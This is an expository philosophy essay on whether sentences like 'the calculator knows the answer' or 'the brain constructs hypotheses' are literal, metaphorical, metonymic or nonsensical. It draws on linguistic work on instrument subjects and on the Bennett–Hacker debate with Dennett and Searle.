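# Whether Machines Literally Think, Know or Understand: Literal and Metonymic Attribution of Cognitive Predicates

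## What it means to say that a machine knows or understands something

People often say things like "The calculator knows that 17 times 23 is 391", "The phone thinks it is in the car park" and "The chat assistant understood the question". Each sentence applies to a machine a verb that people mostly apply to one another. Philosophers disagree about whether such sentences are ever literally true or are only a manner of speaking. The disagreement now extends to language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT are built around a language model.

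When someone presses a calculator's keys, its circuits change state and the display shows the right answer. Nobody disputes these facts, but it is an open question how to interpret "knows" in the sentence "The calculator knows the answer."

### Six readings of the sentence

A predicate is the part of a sentence used to say something about its subject. In "The kettle is hot" the predicate is "is hot", and in the calculator sentence it is "knows that 17 times 23 is 391". A speaker applies a predicate literally when she uses it in its ordinary sense and means it to be true of the thing she names. Someone who calls the kettle hot normally means that the kettle itself has a high temperature.

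Read literally, the calculator sentence is true or false depending on what knowing requires. *Defining Knowledge* (2024), which applies philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models, includes the philosopher Crispin Sartwell's undemanding definition of knowledge as true belief. But Sartwell does not count a lucky guess as a belief, and he holds that nobody can have one belief without related ones. Someone who believes that 17 times 23 is 391, for example, presumably also believes that 391 is a number and that it is larger than 23. A pocket calculator seems to have no such beliefs, so by Sartwell's definition the sentence looks literally false. It would be literally true if knowing required only reliably giving the right answer, but that definition might also attribute knowledge to a printed multiplication table.

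*Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out an argument that language models have beliefs, because they seem to know a lot about the world and knowledge is a special kind of belief. A reader who finds it absurd to credit a calculator with beliefs can accept that knowledge is a kind of belief but deny that language models really know anything.

A speaker may also intend the sentence as a metaphor. The calculator resembles a knower, such as a well-drilled pupil, because it answers immediately and correctly. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a related position, fictionalism, on which people pretend that a chat assistant has beliefs because this makes conversation easier, without committing themselves to the claim that it has them.

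On the metonymic reading, the knower is a person. Someone learns the product of two numbers by using a calculator, and the speaker applies the verb "know" to the calculator instead of its user. The philosopher Éloïse Boisseau argues in *The Metonymical Trap* (2024) that all talk of machines knowing and calculating is derivative in this way.

"Knows" may also have acquired a new technical sense, as "work" did in physics, where a man who holds a heavy suitcase motionless does no work on it, however tired he gets. An engineer could stipulate that a device "knows" a fact if it returns that fact on request, and the calculator sentence would then be true. But it would no longer conflict with the view that calculators don't know things in the ordinary sense. Carrie Figdor, in *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, distinguishes two versions of this reading as applied to fruit flies and other non-human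 organisms, and rejects both. The borrowed word refers either to a mere pattern of behaviour or to a weaker capacity related to the human one.

Finally, "The calculator knows that 17 times 23 is 391" might be nonsense. The entry *Category Mistakes* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives "The number two is blue" as a standard example of a sentence that seems wrong in a different way from "2 + 2 = 5". One sign of the difference is that "The number two isn't blue" sounds about as odd as the original, whereas the negation of a plain falsehood is plainly true. Most people who reject the calculator sentence would probably readily accept "The calculator does not know that 17 times 23 is 391", which is some evidence that they find the original false and not senseless. The evidence is weak, because people also say that something "does not know" when they mean that the question of knowledge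 doesn't arise, as with a stone. Theorists also disagree about what makes category mistakes odd. Some have classed them as ungrammatical, others as meaningless, without a truth value, or simply false, and W. V. Quine dismissed the charge of meaninglessness as "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences".

The charge still has serious defenders. The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker, whose argument is the starting point of *The Metonymical Trap*, hold that it makes sense to say that a whole human being constructs hypotheses, but not that a brain does. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan (2022) argues that it is a category mistake to treat a bare language model's ability to predict which words are likely to follow which as knowledge of geography. He thinks it is at least intelligible to ask whether the complete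 question-answering system built around the model has beliefs, but for the simple systems he was discussing, his answer is no. He leaves open that some later system could deserve the description.

### Likeness and connection

Metaphor and metonymy are both figurative uses of language. According to the entry *Metaphor* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, taking an expression figuratively means reinterpreting it in a way that departs from a literal understanding but still draws on it. Reading "the machine knows" as metaphor or metonymy therefore presupposes that "knows" is literally true of something, presumably people.

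A metaphor rests on likeness. Someone who calls a large, rough man a gorilla compares him to one. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphor* (1998) reports the standard dictionary account, on which a speaker uses a word for one kind of object in place of another to suggest a likeness between them, and adds that the account's adequacy is open to question. The gorilla example is awkward for this account because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the comparison often relies on properties that people habitually pretend gorillas have, whether or not real gorillas have them. Even so, the speaker intends a comparison of some sort.

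Metonymy relies on a connection between two things rather than a resemblance. When one waiter tells another, "The ham sandwich wants his bill," the waiter means the customer who ordered the sandwich. The word "wants" is literal here, but it applies to the customer, not the sandwich.

The shift can occur in either the subject or the predicate. In the restaurant example, it occurs in the subject. Gawron (2018), in *Deferred Reference*, notes that waiters say "The fries is at table seven", with a singular verb, because they are talking about one customer. The linguist Geoffrey Nunberg, in *Transfers of Meaning*, finds that the predicate shifts in "I am parked out back". A driver with two cars behind the building still says "I" rather than "we", so the pronoun must refer to the driver. The predicate stands for a property that he has through his relation to a parked car. The calculator sentence,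 read as metonymy, most naturally follows this pattern. "The calculator" still names the device, while "knows that 17 times 23 is 391" stands for a property that the device has through its relation to somebody who knows this, or who will know it after looking at the display.

Nunberg adds that such a transfer has to be useful or interesting. "I am parked out back" makes sense when said to the person about to fetch the car. Similarly, telling a shopkeeper that the calculator knows the total is useful because it tells them where to look. It would take closer linguistic tests to determine whether the grammar of such sentences can show more than this.

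Metaphor depends on likeness and metonymy on connection, and this difference affects what would count as progress towards literal knowledge. Suppose a manufacturer improves the calculator so that it speaks its answers, shows the intermediate steps and flags entries that look like typing errors. Each change makes the device behave more like a person who knows arithmetic, so the metaphor becomes more apt. If the likeness ever included everything that knowing consists in, the sentence would be literally true. Greater likeness does not bring a metonymy closer to literal truth. Making a sandwich resemble the customer who ordered it would not make it literally true that the sandwich wants the bill. If the calculator "knows" the product only because its user does, then a slide rule "knows" it in the same sense, though it does not resemble a knower, and adding a voice to the calculator does not give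 it the user's knowledge.

Shanahan writes that it would be a figure of speech to say that Wikipedia knew that Burundi was south of Rwanda. He does not say which figure, but metonymy seems a better candidate than metaphor. Wikipedia bears little resemblance to a knower, but it has many connections with people who know things, both its writers and its readers.

A sentence that has a good metonymic reading may also be literally true. "Caesar built a bridge across the Rhine" is true because his soldiers did the building, but Caesar was capable of carrying timber himself. Anyone who affirms or denies that a machine literally knows something still has to say what knowing requires and show that the machine meets or fails those requirements.

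### What speakers mean, what the words mean, and what is true of the machine

Arguments about sentences like "the machine knows the answer" often treat three separate questions as one. The first is what people intend to claim when they say such things. The second is whether "knows" has the same meaning when applied to a machine as when applied to a person. The third is whether the machine fits the word's meaning, once that meaning is settled.

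People often seem to mean very little when they say that a gadget knows or understands something. They say that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, but Shanahan observes that nobody takes this seriously enough to ask the watch to get it right next time. He regards such remarks as harmless shorthand for processes whose details nobody cares about. He also regards them as examples of what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means interpreting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it were a rational agent.

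In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers who ascribe "credences", or degrees of confidence, to language models generally mean this literally. One way to estimate a credence is to ask a model the same question many times. If it names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 trials out of 100, the researchers infer that its confidence in that proposition is around 95 per cent. Keeling and Street argue that this cannot be shorthand for the probability that one word follows another, because the propositions are about films and countries and not only about words. They think it is also unlikely to be shorthand for a useful number extracted from the model, because many of these researchers say they want honest models and distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a well-calibrated person.

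This result concerns only what speakers mean, as Keeling and Street recognize. They think it plausible that language models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive, and they suspect that current methods might fail to measure credences even if the models had them. Scientists could therefore mean all of these statements literally even if all of them are false.

A speaker who sincerely intends to talk literally may still use a word that does not apply, so whether the word applies is a separate question. Shanahan imagines a woman, Alice, who asks both her friend Bob and a question-answering program which country lies south of Rwanda. Both give the right answer, and Alice remarks that both of them knew it. Her remark leaves open whether "knew" has the same sense for Bob and the program.

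One can explain what it means to say that a machine knows or understands something without settling whether it does. Figdor, in *1. The Problem*, holds that when scientists write that plants decide or that neurons have preferences, the verbs refer to the same thing as they do when applied to humans. But the review *Pieces of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews stresses that she does not say in her book whether neurons really predict anything. The claim that they do might have its full ordinary meaning and still be false. According to the same review, Figdor considers four interpretations (nonsense, metaphorical, technical and literal), but not metonymy. This omission matters because she defends the literal interpretation largely by eliminating its rivals.

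The dispute over whether a pocket calculator knows or understands anything is almost entirely about what those words mean, because there is no mystery about how a calculator works. For language models, people also disagree about the facts. Millière and Buckner argue that researchers cannot determine what a model can do from its training objective alone, and need controlled experiments on its behaviour and internal states.

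### The parties to the dispute, and the separate question of consciousness

Boisseau holds that predicates such as "calculates" and "knows" are literally true only of human agents, and that forgetting this leads people to mistake the instrument for the agent. Literalists such as Figdor instead hold that psychological verbs can keep their ordinary meaning when applied to nonhumans. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, also literalists, make the stronger claim that ChatGPT "can know and believe things" (quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, 2026).

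None of them needs to decide whether machines are conscious, that is, whether they have any subjective experience. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) describes an imaginary chatbot that outperforms humans on every task and supposedly experiences nothing. The paper distinguishes a notion of understanding that includes subjective experience from one that does not, and finds that current discussions of AI conflate the two. Whether the chatbot understands what people tell it depends on which notion is meant. Anyone who adopts the first has to settle whether a machine is conscious before concluding that it understands, but they also need an argument that understanding includes subjective experience.

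Researchers also disagree more about whether language models have beliefs than about whether they are conscious. Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious, but they find positions on whether the models have beliefs ranging from outright denial to realism. Being conscious also does not settle whether something knows a particular fact. A newborn baby presumably has experiences but does not know that 17 times 23 is 391. If a calculator turned out, against all expectation, to feel something when its keys were pressed, we would still have to ask whether it knew the product.

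## Sentences in which the tool is the subject

English speakers often make a tool the subject of an action verb, as in "The key opened the door" or "The calculator worked out the sum", although a person turned the key and pressed the buttons. Linguists call this kind of subject an instrument subject. If "calculator" is the subject of "worked out" only in the way that "key" is the subject of "opened", the sentence may attribute very little to the calculator.

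*The Case for Case* (1968), by the linguist Charles Fillmore, is the classic treatment of instrument subjects. Fillmore proposed that each noun phrase in a sentence has one of a small number of roles in the event, such as the agent, who brings the event about, or the instrument, which the agent uses. "The janitor opened the door with a key" and "The key opened the door" can describe the same event. The key is clearly an instrument in the first sentence, so Fillmore concluded that it is also an instrument in the second, where it is the subject. On his account, an instrument can be the subject when the sentence doesn't mention an agent.

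"The calculator worked out the sum" would then just be "Ann worked out the sum with the calculator" with Ann left out. But the same rule would also turn "Ann worked out the sum with a pencil" into "The pencil worked out the sum", which hardly anyone would say.

### Cranes, pitchforks and forks

The problem also arises outside arithmetic. John can load a truck with a crane or a pitchfork, but "The crane loaded the truck" is a good sentence and "The pitchfork loaded the truck" is not. Alexiadou and Schäfer, in *Instrument Subjects Are Agents or Causers*, take this pair from the linguist Beth Levin and ask why only some instruments can be subjects.

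One answer divides instruments into two kinds. Grimm, in *The Bounds of Subjecthood*, traces it to work by Levin and Malka Rappaport Hovav. Intermediary instruments can perform the action independently, while facilitating instruments only help somebody else perform it. A crane does the lifting itself, even when someone operates it, whereas a pitchfork only helps a person lift. Some verbs, such as "load", allow intermediary instruments as subjects. Others, such as "eat", involve only facilitating instruments, which is why we can say "Carl ate spaghetti with a fork" but not "The fork ate the spaghetti".

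Even if an electric fork wound up the spaghetti and carried it to Carl's mouth unaided, Carl would still be the one eating. Machinery can take over all the work of loading a truck, but only the steps that lead up to a person eating dinner. So whether a tool can be the subject depends on what the verb describes, as well as on how much the tool can do by itself.

Grimm builds his own account around this point. He compares what a verb implies about its subject with what the thing itself is like. "Hit" implies little more than that the subject moves, so "The stick hit the horse" is fine, although a stick does nothing on its own. "Move", as in moving dirt from one place to another, implies sustained activity that brings the result about, so its subject needs some power of its own, which a crane has and a shovel lacks. A bullet in flight has such power too, and people say that a bullet killed the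 president. But they don't say that a bullet murdered him, because "murder" implies that the subject acted deliberately.

On this approach, whether a calculator can work out a sum depends on what "work out" implies about its subject. If it implies only a process that leads from the numbers to the right total, a calculator qualifies much as a crane does. If it also implies understanding what numbers are, the calculator may be more like the bullet.

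### Instruments, causes or agents

Alexiadou and Schäfer reject Fillmore's conclusion that the key is still an instrument when it is the subject. They argue that a tool can be a subject only if it has the role of Causer or Agent.

A Causer is involved in an event that brings about the result, as a storm is when it breaks a window. "The axe broke the window" sounds strange by itself because people imagine somebody holding the axe. "The axe fell off the shelf and broke the window" sounds fine because nobody is controlling the axe as it falls. Ishikawa and Wakamatsu (2017), in *A Review Study on Instrument Subjects*, also connect these sentences with how a person construes an event. Alexiadou and Schäfer borrow a medical example in which a doctor can cure a patient with camomile or with a scalpel, but only "The camomile cured the patient" is acceptable. Unlike a scalpel, camomile goes on working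 after the doctor has administered it.

Knives and keys don't act by themselves in this way, yet "This knife cuts the melon easily" is a good sentence. Alexiadou and Schäfer class the knife as an Agent, meaning that some property of the subject accounts for the event. The knife is sharp, and the key has the right shape for the lock. This would explain why they find "The key opened the door" slightly odd out of context but accept "THIS key opened the door", where the stress suggests that something about this particular key mattered. The same stress does not improve "THIS rag cleaned the dishes".

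Alexiadou and Schäfer's main evidence for two separate roles is that some constructions allow only one of them. In English, one can say that a window broke "from the falling axe" but not that a door opened "from this key". The Greek passive shows the reverse pattern, in which a door can be described as opened "by this key" but not "by the storm". For these judgements, they consulted two English speakers and relied on their own intuitions for German and Greek, and they acknowledge that most of the contrasts are matters of degree.

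Not everyone accepts the division. *Agent, Causer, and Instrument Subjects Are Not Distinct* (2010) argues that people, storms and hammers share one broad role, "Initiator", and that only our knowledge of the world separates them. *Agents and causers as (in-)direct causers* describes this disagreement among linguists more generally. *Transitives with inchoative semantics* (Martin, Schäfer and Pinon, 2023) still sorts inanimate subjects into causers and agents.

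Neither side needs to treat "The crane loaded the truck" as a figure of speech, because the sentence reports what the crane did, whatever linguists call the crane's role. This gives some support to reading "The calculator worked out the sum" literally. The support is limited, because Alexiadou and Schäfer state that an Agent need not be human, be animate or have intentions. A key can be an Agent in their sense without performing what a philosopher would call an action.

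A tool's position in the sentence may also affect how people think of it. *What Makes an Agent an Agent?* reports an experiment that used 39 pairs of Italian sentences. The 93 participants rated how far the tools, people and things acted on had five properties typical of agents. Some of the ratings varied with the noun's grammatical position, and others depended on word meanings and general knowledge. Making a calculator the subject of a sentence might therefore add to the impression that it is doing something.

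### The formula for "I am parked out back"

Nunberg's account of "I am parked out back" suggests another way that "worked out" could take a calculator as its subject. The verb might be literally true only of the user but acquire a derived sense that is true of the device. His *Transfers of Meaning* (1995) gives a general rule, predicate transfer, for deriving such senses.

Take two sets of things, A and B, with no members in common, and a function h that pairs things in A with things in B. The function has to be salient, meaning that the speaker and hearer readily have the connection in mind. Any predicate F that applies to things in A then has a counterpart F′, spelt the same way, that applies to things in B. In slightly simplified notation:

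F′(y) if and only if ∃x (h(x) = y and F(x))

In words, F′ is true of y if F is true of some x that h pairs with y. In the parking example, A contains cars, B contains drivers, and h pairs each car with its driver. The derived sense of "parked out back" is true of a driver if some car that h pairs with him is literally parked out back.

Suppose Ann multiplies 17 by 23 on her calculator, reads the display and writes down 391. A friend says, "The calculator got 391." To treat this as predicate transfer, let F be "got 391", and assume it is literally true only of people. A contains people, B contains calculators, and h pairs each person with the calculator she used for this multiplication. F′ is then true of a calculator if somebody used it for this multiplication and got 391. Ann did, so the friend's remark is true, even though on this assumption the calculator didn't literally get anything.

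Nunberg tests which part of a sentence has shifted in meaning by adding a second predicate. A driver can say "I am parked out back and have been waiting for fifteen minutes", but not "I am parked out back and may not start", because "I" still refers to the driver. Similarly, "The calculator got 391 and needs a new battery" is fine, while "The calculator got 391 and is late for her train" is not, so "the calculator" refers to the device and not to Ann. This counts against treating it like "the ham sandwich" in "The ham sandwich wants his bill". But it doesn't show that "got 391" has a derived sense, because the subject would also refer to the device if the sentence were literally true of the calculator.

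The formula has a problem if Ann misreads the display, for example by writing down 397 when it shows 391. The formula then implies that the calculator got 397, because the person who used it did. But most people would say that the calculator got 391 and Ann got it wrong. If Ann presses the equals key and leaves without looking, nobody has got 391, but it still seems right to say that the calculator has.

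Someone who favours transfer could connect the tool to people differently, by saying that the calculator "got 391" in the sense that anyone who read its display correctly would get 391. This gives the right result in both cases and still makes people's reading of the display essential. But it transfers to the tool what would be true of a possible reader, rather than what is true of the actual user. A literalist can reply that "got 391" means only that the calculation came out at 391, which needs no reader.

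Predicate transfer can also produce metaphors. Bezuidenhout (2008), in *Metaphorical Singular Reference*, uses it to explain metaphors such as "That festering sore must go", said of a derelict house. In her account, the metaphor connects the properties directly, without first pairing one object with another. So proving that "knows" has a derived sense when people apply it to calculators would not show that the sense is metonymic.

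### One sense or two

Linguists and philosophers have several tests for whether a word has the same sense in two uses. One is to apply the word to two subjects at once. "The suitcase and the curtains are light" sounds like a pun if the curtains are pale, because "light" has two senses. "The goose and the aeroplane both flew over the house" is not a pun, although geese and aeroplanes stay in the air by different means. "The goose and the accountant both flew to Lisbon" is a pun, because the accountant was a passenger. By this test, "fly" has a special sense for passengers but not for aeroplanes.

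"Ann and the calculator both added the column" passes this test, if a little stiffly. "Ann and the calculator both know that 17 times 23 is 391" sounds like a joke, perhaps because "know" has two senses here, or perhaps because the sentence is obviously false of the calculator. "Ann and the doorknob both know the answer" is funny too, and nobody would posit a special sense of "know" for doorknobs. Fillmore also noticed that "John broke the window" and "A hammer broke the window" are both fine, but "John and a hammer broke the window" is not. He attributed this to their different roles, even though "broke" seems to mean the same thing throughout. Passing the test isn't conclusive either, since a cooperative listener may take "added" loosely, to mean that Ann and the calculator both produced a total.

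Denial gives a second test. If a word has two unrelated senses, a speaker can affirm it in one sense and deny it in the other without contradiction. A geographer can say of the side of a river that this bank is not a bank. "The aeroplane flew to Oslo, but it didn't fly" sounds contradictory, and so do "The calculator added the column, but it didn't add it" and "The calculator knows the answer, but it doesn't know it". "It knows the answer, but it doesn't *really* know it" is easy to understand, but "really" works just as well with a figure of speech. Someone can call a man a gorilla and add that he isn't really one, without giving "gorilla" a second literal sense. The ease of the denial suggests that many speakers don't mean "knows" entirely literally here, but it doesn't show whether they are using metaphor, metonymy or pretence. A philosopher who insists that calculators don't "really"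 add shows only that she has a demanding view of addition.

In the paraphrase test, one replaces a word with a description of its meaning and checks whether the description fits both uses. "Moves through the air without touching the ground" fits both geese and aeroplanes. "Produces the total of the given numbers" fits both Ann and the calculator, but those who deny that calculators really add will say that "applies a rule that she understands to the given numbers" fits only Ann. As a paraphrase of "knows the answer", "gives the right answer when asked" fits both reasonably well, but "correctly believes that this is the answer" probably fits only Ann. The result depends mostly on which paraphrase one chooses. People who already think that addition requires understanding will object that "produces the total" leaves out the important part, while others will object that the longer description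 adds something extra.

These tests provide good evidence that "flies" has one sense for geese and aeroplanes, and weaker evidence that "adds" has one sense for Ann and the calculator. Paul Grice's principle against multiplying senses would strengthen the case for "adds". The tests are inconclusive for "knows" and do not decide between the parties.

### The pencil and the calculator

The comparison between pencils and calculators goes back to *Instruments as agents* (Schlesinger 1989), which contrasts its own treatment of instruments with Fillmore's. In the version that Alexiadou and Schäfer quote, Sheila extracts the square root of 1369 with either paper and pencil or a pocket calculator. "The pocket calculator extracted the square root of 1369" is acceptable, but "The pencil extracted the square root of 1369" is not. The same is true with "worked out the sum".

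A connection between user and tool is not enough to explain what people say. If the calculator sentence were a simple metonymy, speakers could apply to a tool any verb that is true of the person using it. Ann worked out the sum, and h in Nunberg's formula can pair her with her pencil as easily as with her calculator, so "worked out the sum" should have a derived sense that is true of the pencil. The same metonymy should allow "The bullet murdered the president" and "The baton is conducting Tchaikovsky's Fifth Symphony", which Alexiadou and Schäfer list as unacceptable.

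A literalist can easily explain why people say that the calculator worked out the sum but don't say this of the pencil. When Ann uses a pencil, she does the multiplying and carrying, and the pencil leaves marks where she moves it. When she uses a calculator, she enters the numbers and the circuits carry out the steps, so on this view the calculator did work out the sum. The same explanation covers the crane and the pitchfork, where nobody suspects a figure of speech. The literalist can also argue that if "work out" required a mind in the way that "murder" requires an intention, "The calculator worked out the sum" should sound as bad as "The bullet murdered the president", but it sounds ordinary.

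Defenders of metonymy might first appeal to Nunberg's requirement that a transfer be useful. It rarely matters which pencil someone used, because any other would have done as well. When it does matter which tool was used, sentences with the tool as subject sound better. A museum guide could probably say "This pen signed the armistice", although no pen signs anything by itself. But usefulness doesn't explain why "The abacus worked out the sum" sounds worse than the same sentence about a calculator. An abacus is just as specialised for arithmetic, and it may matter just as much that Ann used one. The obvious difference is that with an abacus Ann has to move the beads and do the carrying herself.

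A better reply is that speakers transfer the verb to a tool only when it takes over steps the user would otherwise have to perform. This condition separates the calculator from the pencil and the abacus just as well as the literal explanation does. Someone who shares Boisseau's view can then accept everything the literalist says about the circuits, but add that working out a sum also involves taking the figures to stand for numbers, which Ann still has to do. The calculator's contribution would explain why people apply the verb to it, without making the verb literally true of it.

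Longer sentences are consistent with both explanations. Alexiadou and Schäfer note that a chisel can be "cutting a sandalwood" but not "cutting a sandalwood into a statuette", presumably because the carver decides what shape the wood will take. Similarly, "The calculator worked out the monthly payments" sounds natural, but "The calculator worked out that Ann couldn't afford the house" is doubtful if Ann chose which costs to include and how much she could spare. What people will say of the calculator depends on how much of the task it performs. The literalist takes this as a sign that people are describing the device accurately, while the defender of metonymy holds that they extend the verb to a tool only when it does enough of the task.

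The literal explanation is simpler and accounts more easily for "murder". A defender of metonymy has to explain why people don't say that a bullet murdered someone, even though the bullet certainly takes over part of the killer's task. Perhaps it is because "murder" assigns blame, and blaming the bullet would be pointless, whereas people who say that the calculator worked something out mostly want to say where the answer came from. That is possible, but it is an additional explanation. The acceptability of these sentences therefore slightly favours a literal reading of "worked out", but it can't establish one, because people also find it natural to say that the sun went down.

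None of this carries over easily to "knows". Ann can work out the product with a calculator, but she can't *know* it with a calculator in the way that she opens a door with a key, because knowing is a state and not something she does with a tool. She can put the calculator away and still know the product. A literalist about "knows" therefore can't appeal to the crane that loaded the truck, and a defender of metonymy needs a link other than the one between an action and its tool, such as the link between a source of information and the people who learn from it.

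## The person, the brain and the machine as subjects of psychological verbs

The verb "open" can take a person, a machine or a gust of wind as its subject. Verbs such as "think", "learn" and "pity" seem to allow fewer kinds of subject, and philosophers have argued since antiquity about which ones. Aristotle writes in *On the Soul* that saying the soul is angry is as inexact as saying it weaves or builds houses. He thinks it better to say that the man pities, learns or thinks with his soul.

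According to *Body and Soul in Aristotle*, Aristotle often thinks of the soul as a set of capacities and not as the thing that has them. On this reading, a man thinks with his soul much as a weaver weaves with skill, which improves the cloth but does not itself do the weaving. So "with his soul" need not mean that the soul is a tool, as a key is when someone opens a door with it.

Scholars disagree about whether Aristotle was ruling anything out. Carter argues in *Does the Soul Weave?* that Aristotle's analysis implies that the soul does weave, and notes that readers have traditionally assumed it does not. If Carter is right, the passage gives little support to the modern arguments that quote it, although those arguments do not depend on it.

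### Wittgenstein on machines and living human beings

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a similar doubt about machines. In the *Blue Book* of 1933, he discussed whether a machine could think, years before the computing pioneer Alan Turing attended his lectures in Cambridge, as Ball, Helliwell and Rossi note in their *Introduction* (2025) to a collection on Wittgenstein and AI. The sentence "A machine thinks" seemed to him somehow nonsensical, like asking whether the number 3 has a colour. In his view, the trouble wasn't that nobody had yet built a machine that could think.

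Wittgenstein was less blunt in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In section 359 he asks whether a machine could think, and then whether the human body is such a machine, since it surely comes as close as possible to being one. In section 360 he considers the objection that a machine surely can't think. He denies that this is an empirical statement, because we say only of human beings and what is like them that they think. He adds that we also say it of dolls, and no doubt of spirits.

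These remarks are about how people use the word "think", not what engineers can build. They also don't rule out a machine that is like a human being in whatever way matters.

Wittgenstein says more about that likeness in section 281. (The publisher's summary of Boisseau's chapter mistakenly gives the number as 103.) He says that only a living human being, and "what resembles (behaves like) a living human being", can have sensations, see or be blind, hear or be deaf, and be conscious or unconscious. Most of these words come in pairs of opposites. A stone doesn't see, but it isn't blind either, because only something of a kind that sees can be blind. So the remark concerns which subjects these words can apply to, not only which sentences are true. It doesn't mention knowing or calculating.

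### From the little man to the mereological fallacy

In 1971 the philosopher Anthony Kenny used section 281 to criticize psychologists, physiologists and computer experts for taking words that apply to complete human beings or animals and applying them to brains or electrical systems. Some defended this as a harmless teaching device, but Kenny thought it bred confusion and called it the homunculus ("little man") fallacy. Suppose someone explains how Ann sees a tree by saying that her brain looks at an image of the tree. We then need to explain how her brain looks at the image, because we have in effect put a little man inside Ann's head to do her seeing for her.

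The mereological fallacy, named after mereology, the study of parts and wholes, is the error of ascribing to a part what makes sense only when said of the whole. In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, Bennett and Hacker (2006) credit Kenny with noticing the error before them. They chose a different name from his because they found that neuroscientists would dismiss the idea of a little man in the brain as childish and then ascribe thoughts to the brain itself.

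Bennett and Hacker usually object to sentences such as "The brain constructs hypotheses". A scientist constructs hypotheses when she considers what might explain her results, proposes an explanation and perhaps defends it against a colleague. Her brain does none of this, although she couldn't do it without her brain. Bennett and Hacker hold that the sentence about the brain has no sense, not that it is false in the way that "The brain weighs ten kilograms" is false. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of their 2003 book, *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience*, emphasizes this point. They accept "The brain does not construct hypotheses" only as a way of rejecting the whole form of words.

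Strictly speaking, "The brain constructs hypotheses" is not a fallacy, because a fallacy is a bad argument and this sentence isn't an argument. Smit and Hacker, in *Seven misconceptions about the mereological fallacy*, call it an illicit predication that leads to invalid inferences. Someone who accepts the sentence may go on to ask what evidence the brain relied on, or whether it was careless. These questions follow reasonably enough from the original sentence, which is where the error lies.

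The same thing can sometimes be true of both a part and the whole. If Ann's hand is sunburnt, Ann is sunburnt. Bennett and Hacker accept that a leg can hurt and a head can itch, so even some psychological verbs apply to parts of the body. Other verbs apply to the whole but not to its parts, and many of these have nothing to do with minds. An aeroplane flies but its engines do not, and a clock keeps time but its fusee, the grooved cone that evens out the mainspring's pull, does not.

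In 1969 Daniel Dennett distinguished explanations that concern a person from explanations that concern events in the nervous system. As Hornsby (2000) describes his early view in *Personal and Sub-Personal*, mental entities belong only in non-mechanistic explanations, so it makes no sense to identify them with brain states. Bennett and Hacker reply that their contrast is different, since a clock's timekeeping is entirely mechanical but still belongs to the whole clock.

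But the clock example doesn't show that only whole people think, because some verbs apply to a part as well as to the whole. A person digests food, and so does her stomach. We need a reason to class "thinks" with "keeps time", which applies only to the whole clock, rather than with "digests", and Bennett and Hacker find one in behaviour. An animal that knows something can act in ways it couldn't if it were ignorant. It moves closer to see better or jumps out of a predator's way, and brains don't do such things.

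They apply this to the biologist J. Z. Young's claim that the brain contains knowledge just as books and computers do. They argue that scientists can learn things from a brain just as they can learn a tree's age from its rings, but nobody concludes that the tree trunk contains a record in the way a book does. The brain also doesn't possess information as a person does, because it can't do anything with it. On their view, knowledge is an ability, and the ability belongs to the one who acts.

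### Dennett's extended verbs

Dennett and John Searle answered Bennett and Hacker at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association in New York, and the exchange appeared as the book *Neuroscience and Philosophy* (2007). Dennett granted that attributing fully fledged beliefs to part of a brain would be wrong. But he argued that parts of our brains do things strikingly like guessing and deciding, that this was a surprising discovery, and that the likeness justifies stretching the words to cover them. He suggested that part of a brain can "sort of believe" that there is an open door ahead, just as a small child can sort of believe that her father is a doctor before she really knows what a doctor is.

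Bennett and Hacker accept that a young child can "sort of" believe that her father is a doctor, but they reject the comparison with the brain. The girl says "Daddy is a doctor" and points to her father's office when someone asks where the doctor is. If she watches the cat disappear under the sofa and then goes to look there, she thinks that the cat is under it. "Sort of" is a fair description because she meets some of the ordinary criteria for having a belief and fails others. A region of her cortex meets none of them. In their view, brains sort of believe things only in the sense that they are sort of oceans, since both are grey and wrinkled and have currents running through them.

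The joke is a little unfair to Dennett. He claims that the likeness between certain brain processes and guessing is useful, and those processes may explain a good deal about why a person says that the cat is under the sofa. A brain's wrinkles explain nothing about that, so a likeness based on them doesn't refute his claim.

Dennett also questioned their authority to say what makes sense. Sage reports his argument in *Neuroscience and Philosophy*, a review with the same title as the book. There is no fixed set of rules for proper usage, and finding out how people use words is itself empirical research. Philosophers who rely only on their own sense of the language may be relying on something peculiar to themselves. Neuroscientists, programmers and engineers talk of brains and devices as wanting and realizing things, and Dennett thinks this has helped them find better explanations.

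In reply, Bennett and Hacker accept that old words can be given new uses. Scientists could agree to call a brain conscious when it is in the state that accompanies its owner's being conscious, though Bennett and Hacker can't see what anyone would gain. They also agree that scientists often extend concepts fruitfully by analogy, as when physicists modelled electricity on the flow of water and arrived at a testable mathematical theory. But they deny that describing parts of the brain as "sort of" believing has achieved anything comparable.

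Bennett and Hacker's example is a split-brain patient, in whom a surgeon has cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. When experimenters show pictures to only one half, the patient may behave very oddly. Some neuroscientists explain this by saying that one hemisphere doesn't know what the other can see. Bennett and Hacker answer that the cut connection, together with the known functions of each hemisphere, already explains part of the behaviour, and that calling a hemisphere "ignorant" only redescribes the rest while seeming to explain it.

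This reply is a partial concession. If a new use of "believes" is acceptable whenever it is useful, then "The brain believes that there is a door" could be acceptable, depending partly on how the research turns out. Dennett has also given up the claim that the brain believes things in the full ordinary sense. The remaining disagreement is about how useful the extended senses of these words are, and neither side settles it by pointing to a few successes or failures.

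### Searle on parts, criteria and digestion

Searle's first objection was to the name. He said a brain is part of a person's body, not part of the person, so the mistake, if there is one, is a category mistake rather than a confusion of part with whole. Bennett and Hacker reply that Jack's brain is as much a part of Jack as his legs are. They concede that people would hesitate to call it part of a "person", a word that brings responsibilities and rights to mind. They compare the case to that of London, which was part of the United Kingdom when the United Kingdom belonged to the European Union but was not itself a member.

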